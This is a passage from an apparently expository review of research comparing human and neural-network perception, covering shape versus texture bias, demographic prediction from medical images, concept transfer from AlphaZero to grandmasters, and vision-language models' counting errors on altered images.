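Malhotra and colleagues think that people miss the pattern because they struggle to connect a feature to a category. To learn the segment rule, a participant could remember the colours of all five segments, compare them with earlier pictures from the same category, and rule out the colours that don't recur. Doing this for five categories at once would strain or exceed the capacity of people's visual working memory, whereas a network has no comparable limit. A network can therefore readily use a feature that people can hardly use even when they are looking straight at it.

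Limited memory explains why people failed even when they knew the rule. It doesn't fully explain why they preferred shape to begin with. For that, the researchers point to the biases that people bring to a new task. Those biases could come from experience, since the participants had spent their lives in a world where shape may be the best guide to what an object is. Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which intensive teaching of new categories gave very young children a preference for shape.

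They reply that experience doesn't have this effect on networks. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures altered to make it favour shape, and froze 49 of its 50 layers so that only the last could change. The network still used the extra feature when it was the better predictor. This is good evidence that a network's earlier training constrains it less than a person's past does. It doesn't show where the human preference comes from, because a lifetime of handling objects differs from ImageNet in far more than its statistics.

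The network also had more practice than people did. It trained on 2,000 pictures until its errors stopped falling, while people in the main experiments saw 300 pictures for a second each. Malhotra and colleagues accept that with much more training some people might have switched to a more predictive feature such as patch size. More practice seems less likely to have helped people learn the single patch, which they had not begun to learn after 500 pictures with no shape to distract them.

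### Sex from photographs of the retina

In medicine, networks have found patterns in images that specialists had studied for decades. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5). According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the network also estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years and identified smokers with an AUC of 0.71.

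Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had repeated the result two years later. Others soon did, but with lower scores. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93, and an accuracy of 78.6% on photographs from an outside source. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.80 using 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of eye patients, and 0.90 using three-dimensional scans of the retina. The pattern is therefore real, but how well a network can detect it depends on the patients and the type of image.

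In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) asked 26 ophthalmologists to judge sex from retinal images. The ophthalmologists scored no better than chance and no better than 31 people without their training. They presumably have little practice at this, since they normally know a patient's sex before they look at the eye. Unlike the participants who sorted coloured objects, they had never received feedback on the task.

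Researchers have only partly identified which features the networks use. Korot and colleagues found that their model did worse on patients with disease of the fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision, so the fovea seems to matter. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) describes networks that identified the sex of patients with retinas damaged by diabetes. These networks did well given their small training set, which might mean that the disease adds differences between the sexes that healthy eyes lack. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features the networks use as elusive, even with heatmaps.

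### Race from X-rays

The cue is more puzzling when a network predicts race, since race is largely a social category. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. When each network was tested on new patients from the collection it was trained on, AUCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. On patients from the other collections, AUCs were still 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the racial group and collections. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96 for whole scans) and mammograms (0.81).

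According to Gichoya and colleagues, radiologists widely assume that nobody can do this. That assumption is weaker evidence about human ability than the ophthalmologists' test scores, because radiologists don't normally attempt the task.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. If body build revealed race, for instance, a model given only a patient's body-mass index should predict race well.

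| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

All of these perform far worse than the image models. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which include bone, left AUCs of about 0.95. Training a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases had a larger effect. Its AUC was 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the recorded labels alone suggest.

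Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images to find where the information was. They covered each square of a three-by-three grid in turn, and the networks' performance hardly dropped. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Covering the regions that heatmaps marked as important lowered the AUC but left it at 0.67 or more. Predictions stayed better than chance when the researchers shrank the X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels. When a filter removed everything but fine detail, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

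These tests rule out a single mark in one place, such as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays, but not a difference spread over the whole image. Later work suggests a difference of this kind. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a finding that a model can predict race from a histogram of grey levels, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. That would be consistent with the failure to locate the cue. The same paper also identifies the position of the patient relative to the X-ray machine as a major contributor.

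The way hospitals take the images could therefore explain much of the result. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely, because networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment still worked. They also assumed that the hospitals in two of the collections used the same procedures for everyone. *RadDiff* (2026) instead attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, such as how the image was taken. This finding is based on a vision transformer trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, with equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients, and a system that describes differences between sets of images in words. The evidence is indirect, because a network doesn't necessarily use the differences that the system describes.

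*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study, found that models could accurately predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at other hospitals. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other hospitals. The researchers concluded that the models were predicting race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients.

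A network that can identify race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet. If the diagnostic models had been using race as a shortcut, their training should have strengthened that encoding. Gichoya and colleagues had suspected that models do use race, because diagnostic models in earlier studies performed differently across racial groups, but their own experiments didn't test this.

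### Teaching people what a network has learned

If specialists miss a pattern because they have never practised finding it, training might help. Delavari and colleagues tested this by training a network to classify sex from images of the retina. They studied visualisations of what the network was using and turned their observations into testable hypotheses. They then taught ophthalmologists to look for the features they had found. The ophthalmologists' scores rose significantly, with a very large effect size (Cohen's d = 2.63).

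Telling people what to look for had made no difference with the coloured objects. One likely reason for the contrast is that the segment and patch rules required people to remember a different colour or place for each of five categories. Judging sex involves only two answers, and a feature that indicates "male" does so in every eye.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of teaching chess grandmasters ideas that the researchers themselves could not fully describe. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

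The researchers represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for directions where

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each move $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity in the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ its activity in the worse one. The method favours directions with few non-zero entries, which should make each one more likely to represent a single idea.

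Most of the directions were of no use for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested each by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether the weaker version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To rule out concepts that the weaker version could already apply, they kept only those for which it matched fewer than 20% of the full program's best moves. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games accounted for them about as well as AlphaZero's did, which left fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

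Four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
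| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Although the detour looks like a waste of time, AlphaZero's plan depends on it. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better only because Black's pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

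The grandmaster could see all the pieces, so the difficulty was judging which possibilities deserved attention. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have strong prior beliefs about which ideas suit a position, such as the value of keeping the queen, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material. This resembles the preference for shape, although the human habits usually work well in chess.

The gains are modest evidence of learning. Only four people took part, and with four puzzles per concept, a difference of one puzzle could easily be luck. The new puzzles may also have been easier. A "correct" answer meant matching AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves from it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

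Schut and colleagues also had difficulty saying what the puzzles for one concept had in common, perhaps because human vocabulary was not enough. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers might use ideas that players have no words for, or they might hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to extract.

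## Which visual features people and networks rely on

When people sorted unfamiliar objects, they mostly went by shape, even when another feature was a better guide. It is harder to tell which features people and networks use to recognise familiar things. A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one they used. Researchers have made pictures in which the two suggest different animals, removed one of the two, and checked whether people and networks make mistakes on the same pictures.

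### The cue-conflict test

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used neural style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture but gives it the colours and fine patterns of another. They made 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures. They used only objects and textures that all four tested networks had classified correctly.

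Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure was shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape, ignoring any answer that matches neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues found that people had a shape bias of 95.9%, while four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. They concluded that people recognise objects by shape and these networks by texture.

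One reason may be that classifying ImageNet pictures requires little knowledge of shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then gave every picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. On these pictures the patch network scored 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%. This ResNet-50 also had a shape bias of 81% in the conflict test, so the architecture doesn't force a network to rely on texture.

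### The effect of cropping and other changes to training images

Developers usually alter training pictures at random to give a network more variety, a practice called data augmentation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this has a large effect on shape bias. The standard method crops each picture to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges that part to full size. A small crop may show plenty of an animal's fur but little of its outline. When the researchers always cropped from the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

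They then kept the random crops and added other changes one at a time. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
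| Random noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network follows shape in most conflicts without having seen any stylised paintings, though it is less accurate on ordinary photographs. Changing the architecture or the training goal had a smaller effect and never produced a network that mainly followed shape.

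Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to name either the shape or the texture in conflicting images. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two cues then differ only in scale. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. In ImageNet-trained networks, the later layers contained more information about shape than the final decisions reflected. A network can therefore have a low shape bias even if it has learned about shape.

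### Problems with the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws in the original test:

- The texture cues are impure. Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline from the texture picture.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network combines evidence from the whole image, so this makes texture more available than shape.
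- The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

The first two flaws could make networks look more biased towards texture than they are, and the third could make people look more biased towards shape. These criticisms don't establish how much each flaw changed the scores.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how recognisable the cues are by asking 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of images. For the original conflict images, agreement between the answers was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't identify.

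Networks also did poorly on these images. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all the labels they knew, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias doesn't reflect failures like this because it is a ratio. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

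Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with separate pictures for shape and texture, and scored models by how highly they ranked the correct label. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. However, a different choice of categories could have changed the result, because the shape pictures came from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and the texture pictures came from ten others, such as strawberries.

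### Shading and unusual viewpoints

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues ran a conflict test that avoids several of these problems (*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, 2026). They took images of 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles, covered the objects with textures from other categories, and left the background black. In the flat version, each object was a silhouette filled with texture. The other version added shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another.

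The five networks had an average shape bias of 56% on the flat images and 70% on the shaded ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 also scored 56% on the flat images, far above its 22% in the original test. The two tests used different objects and categories, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the background, but we would expect the higher score if covering the background in the original test had exaggerated the preference for texture. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised pictures scored only 58%, so the benefit of stylised training seems to depend heavily on the test.

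People were much better than networks at using shape. When asked to name the shape, people were right 87% of the time on flat images and 92% on shaded ones. Networks weren't given that instruction, so the tasks weren't identical. On the flat images, networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%. Even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, they would have scored only just over 60%.

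Shading also affected people and networks differently. It raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when they saw an object from an unusual angle, but made no difference from familiar angles, where they scored 95% with or without it. Networks gained about 12 percentage points from familiar angles and 8 from unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. This is plausible, but people had little room to improve from familiar angles, which could account for part of the contrast.

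The researchers also retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer to classify these images by shape, which raised its accuracy on shaded images from 62% to 97.7%. The test included images used in training, and all the images came from the same 100 models, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would classify new objects. It still supports the earlier finding that networks can contain useful information about shape but give it little weight.

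### Preference and reliance

A conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue a model follows when two cues point to different answers. Reliance is how much accuracy a model loses when one cue is missing. A model can strongly prefer a cue without relying on it.

Suppose a model distinguishes cats from elephants with the score

$$1.2 \times \text{texture} + 1.0 \times \text{shape},$$

where each cue is $+1$ if it indicates a cat, $-1$ if it indicates an elephant and 0 if it is missing. A positive score means "cat". An ordinary cat scores 2.2. Without its texture it scores 1.0, which is still correct. A cat with an elephant's skin scores $-0.2$, so the model calls it an elephant. This model follows texture in every conflict, yet removing texture from ordinary photographs doesn't reduce its accuracy at all.

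If shape instead had the larger weight but many photographs hid the animal's outline, the model would classify by shape whenever shape and texture conflicted, and would still need texture to classify the photographs with hidden outlines.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each visual cue by weakening one cue at a time in 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape, the overall outline, by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

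Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names, which avoids the problem with icons. For each suppressed cue, the table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
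| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the conflict test may have made this look like a preference for texture. Modern training more than doubles the ResNet-50's score without local shape, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone. But even with modern training, MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, kept only 21.7% of its accuracy without local shape.

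The researchers suppressed shape more than texture, so comparing the two effects needs care. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the networks' performance more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

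Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids the problem of unequal suppression. When texture was suppressed, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. This network therefore relied on texture more than people did, but the experiment is still good evidence against the idea that networks use texture instead of shape.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

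How much networks rely on each cue also varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images, then suppressed the same cues. To compare collections with different numbers of categories, they rescaled the scores so that 0 meant the accuracy of guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on unaltered images.

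- **Photographs:** disrupting local shape did the most damage. Smoothing the texture or removing colour had little effect.
- **Medical images:** results varied, but removing colour usually caused a large drop. Suppressing texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells, and little effect on images of the retina or skin.
- **Satellite images:** suppressing texture greatly reduced accuracy in all five collections, and removing colour also had a clear effect. Shape mattered less than it did in photographs.

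All these networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come largely from the data and the task. The differences also show why relying on texture isn't always a shortcut. A repeating pattern is a large part of what makes something a ploughed field or a residential area when seen from above.

### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Two observers can use the same cues overall and still find different pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare observers with error consistency, which measures how far they err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

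$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is

$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

For two observers who are each 90% accurate, this is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If they actually agree on 85% of items, then

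$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17.$$

When two observers agree on 85% of items, most of that agreement comes from both usually being right. A $\kappa$ of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same items.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks on conflict images, silhouettes and line drawings. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for conflict images and line drawings. This is strong evidence that different images were difficult for people and for these networks. High consistency would be weaker evidence of a shared strategy, because different strategies can produce the same answers.

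Differences in accuracy also limit how high $\kappa$ can be. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies could agree on at most 79% of images, which would happen if the network was wrong on every image the person got wrong. They would be expected to agree on 52% by chance, so $\kappa$ could not exceed about 0.56.

### Blurring the images

Later models came closer to people. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, had a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest then reported. Some researchers suggested that learning to generate images had made it more human-like.

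Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which acts as a low-pass filter by removing fine detail and keeping the broad pattern. The researchers shrank or blurred pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, without retraining the model, and tested it on a benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted or otherwise unusual images.

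| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Wolff and colleagues think that blurring works because participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is less sensitive to fine detail over such short times. When the researchers filtered pictures according to measurements of this sensitivity, OpenCLIP's error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. So some of the earlier difference probably arose because the networks received detail that people had no time to use. The experiment doesn't show whether blurring would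 help if people could look for longer.

Part of the gain may also come from making OpenCLIP less accurate. A model that is always right shares no errors with people. Its expected and observed agreement with a person both equal the person's accuracy, so $\kappa$ is 0. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 0.67. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average of 0.72. However, matching people's accuracy and shape bias isn't enough to reproduce their mistakes. Imagen has nearly the same accuracy as people and a slightly higher shape bias, but its error consistency is only 0.31.

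### Generative and discriminative training

Imagen's results don't show what generative training does on its own, because Imagen differs from other classifiers in architecture, size and data as well. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept those things fixed and varied only the training goal. Discriminative training teaches a network how likely each label $y$ is for a given picture $x$. Generative training teaches it how likely the picture itself is. The two goals add up to a model of pictures and labels together:

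$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

Researchers trained 11 versions of a network, varying the training from purely discriminative ($\alpha = 0$) to purely generative ($\alpha = 1$). They compared each version with people on six benchmarks, including error consistency, shape bias and judgements of how glossy a surface looks. On every benchmark, the most human-like version used a mixture of the two kinds of training, with the best value of $\alpha$ ranging from about 0.3 to 0.8.

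Shape bias rose with the generative share, reaching nearly 0.7 in the best mixed versions. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a discriminative network can reduce its loss using local texture alone, whereas a generative network must also learn which overall arrangements are likely, and shape is a large part of that. Generative training can therefore increase shape bias, even though blurring alone can explain Imagen's advantage.

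The advantage of mixed training is less surprising on benchmarks that ask a network to name objects, because a purely generative network never learns to assign labels. The best mixture varied by task, and the researchers explained this variation only after seeing the results. On error consistency, the mixed versions scored below Imagen and Stable Diffusion, another large image generator.

### Larger and multimodal models

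Larger models and models trained with language are more like people on some tests than on others. In the original conflict test, ViT-22B has a shape bias of 0.87, far higher than that of the older ImageNet networks. But its error consistency with people is slightly lower than OpenCLIP's, even though OpenCLIP has a much lower shape bias. A model that follows shape more often doesn't necessarily fail on the same pictures as people.

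CLIP came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues suppressed one visual cue at a time. Size doesn't explain this, because the CLIP and DeiT models in that test had the same number of parameters. Training on captions may have helped, but CLIP also learned from different images, and its lead over DeiT was small. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence that language can matter. On images made from small photographs so that shape and texture conflicted, standard networks relied mostly on texture, while networks trained with language guidance relied much more on shape.

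The choice of test affects these conclusions too. Using their replacement test, Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all three OpenCLIP models they examined, while the original conflict images showed this preference in only one. They also found a preference for shape in DINOv2, a family of large models trained on images without captions, so a model doesn't need language to favour shape.

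Training on more varied data can help with unusual images, but the effect has limits. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science*, CLIP's accuracy on unusual images depends little on how closely they resemble its training pictures. But transformers trained only on certain kinds of image, such as photographs or sketches, generalised poorly without enough data from the relevant domain, even at large scale.

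*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tests whether people and multimodal language models, which take both text and images as input, can find objects that don't fit the spatial layout of a scene. People's accuracy was similar across types of object, while the models' accuracy varied widely and never approached the human level. People and models often failed on the same questions but rarely chose the same wrong answer. Error consistency would count those shared failures as agreement because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

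## When models answer from expectation instead of the input

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from vast collections of images and text. These include so many two-eared rabbits that a model can say how many ears a rabbit has without counting them. Counting the ears and recalling the usual number give the same answer for almost every photograph, just as the animal and the ground usually go together in the cow and camel pictures. The answers differ if someone edits a photograph to give the rabbit four ears. People notice the extra ears immediately, but models often answer "two".

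### Counting the parts of altered objects

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part. The other is an edited copy with a different number, such as five heads on a giraffe or six wheels on a car. The researchers asked 16 models how many of that part they could see, with four possible answers that always included the true count and the usual one.

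The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the highest score of the models on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on altered images, with 64.6% and 62.1%.

In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would have produced the usual count about a third of the time. When the models had to supply a number themselves, accuracy was similar (46.8%), and they still gave the usual count for 39.3% of the altered images.

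The human scores are majority votes of 25 people per image, all of whom had passed a short counting test. If each person were right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The scores therefore probably overstate how well one person would do, but they still show that people could easily see the extra and missing parts.

Models gave the usual count more often when the researchers removed parts (64–67% of the time) than when they added parts (22–36%). Models also scored only 20% on altered insects and other crawling creatures, compared with 82% on altered houses. The difference may be because spiders always have eight legs, while the number of chimneys varies from house to house.

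An earlier test produced even lower scores. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a collection of altered images of animals, logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The researchers tested five models released in 2025, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on unaltered images but averaged 17.05% on the main test, where they gave the expected answer 75.70% of the time. On birds with three legs and mammals with five, they averaged 2.12%.

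A model's expectation can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. No model could have memorised these grids, yet accuracy on the changed cell was only 22.44%. In 56.02% of the errors, the model gave the number that fit the surrounding pattern.

### What triggers the usual answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors. The table gives the average change on altered images, in percentage points, when models chose from four answers.

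| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the subject "animal" instead of, say, "parrot" | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before it answers | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase the model's attention to the parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

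The first row suggests that the word "parrot" in the question doesn't trigger the usual answer, since models can recognise a parrot from the picture. The second row supports this, because blurring all of the parrot except its legs makes it harder to recognise. The effect is small, though a sharp leg or feather can still identify a bird.

Warning the models to count only what they could see raised their accuracy to 53.8%. The same warning hardly affected people, who scored 97.8% with it and 97.5% without. A warning should correct a reasonable assumption that the picture is normal, so such an assumption doesn't fully explain the models' failure. Reasoning didn't solve the problem either, but Alzahrani and colleagues tested it only on two small and two large open-weight models. They turned reasoning off for the main comparison, so the 49.5% doesn't measure how well the newest models do with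 reasoning on.

In VLMBias, removing the background had a much larger effect, raising average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and reducing the share of expected answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts models to give the expected answer. It may, but an isolated object is also easier to count.

In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four parts of VLMBias (animals, logos, flags and game boards). He made familiar material look or sound less familiar without removing anything from the picture. One change turned the picture upside down, and the other renamed what the model had to count. For example, a question about an animal's legs became a question about "ITEMs", with one ITEM for each visible leg.

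| Version | Accuracy | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.6% | 76.7% |
| Upside down | 13.3% | 70.9% |
| Renamed | 15.0% | 69.5% |
| Both | 20.7% | 58.9% |

With both changes, all 14 models were more accurate and gave the expected answer less often. Accuracy on animals rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. Turning a picture upside down doesn't make a leg larger or clearer, so better vision doesn't easily explain the improvement. The improvement fits the idea that an upside-down animal is a weaker cue for the usual answer.

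The renaming result seems to conflict with the first row of the *CounterCount* table, but the two studies changed different words. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the animal's name and kept the word "legs". Alam changed how the model had to report the legs, and his new question also asked for the "visible legs in this image" instead of "the legs of this animal". Part of the benefit could come from the word "visible", which directs the model to the image.

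### Whether the models simply see poorly

The rival explanation is that models can't make out the extra leg, so they guess the usual number. A person with poor eyesight might do the same. The 100% scores on unaltered images don't rule this out, because a model can get those right from memory.

Some results do point to poor vision. Models in the VLMBias tests scored 0.44% on altered car logos but 17.57% on altered shoe logos, and the car logos often took up much less of the picture. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy didn't fall as the number rose, which is what we would expect if the models weren't counting there.

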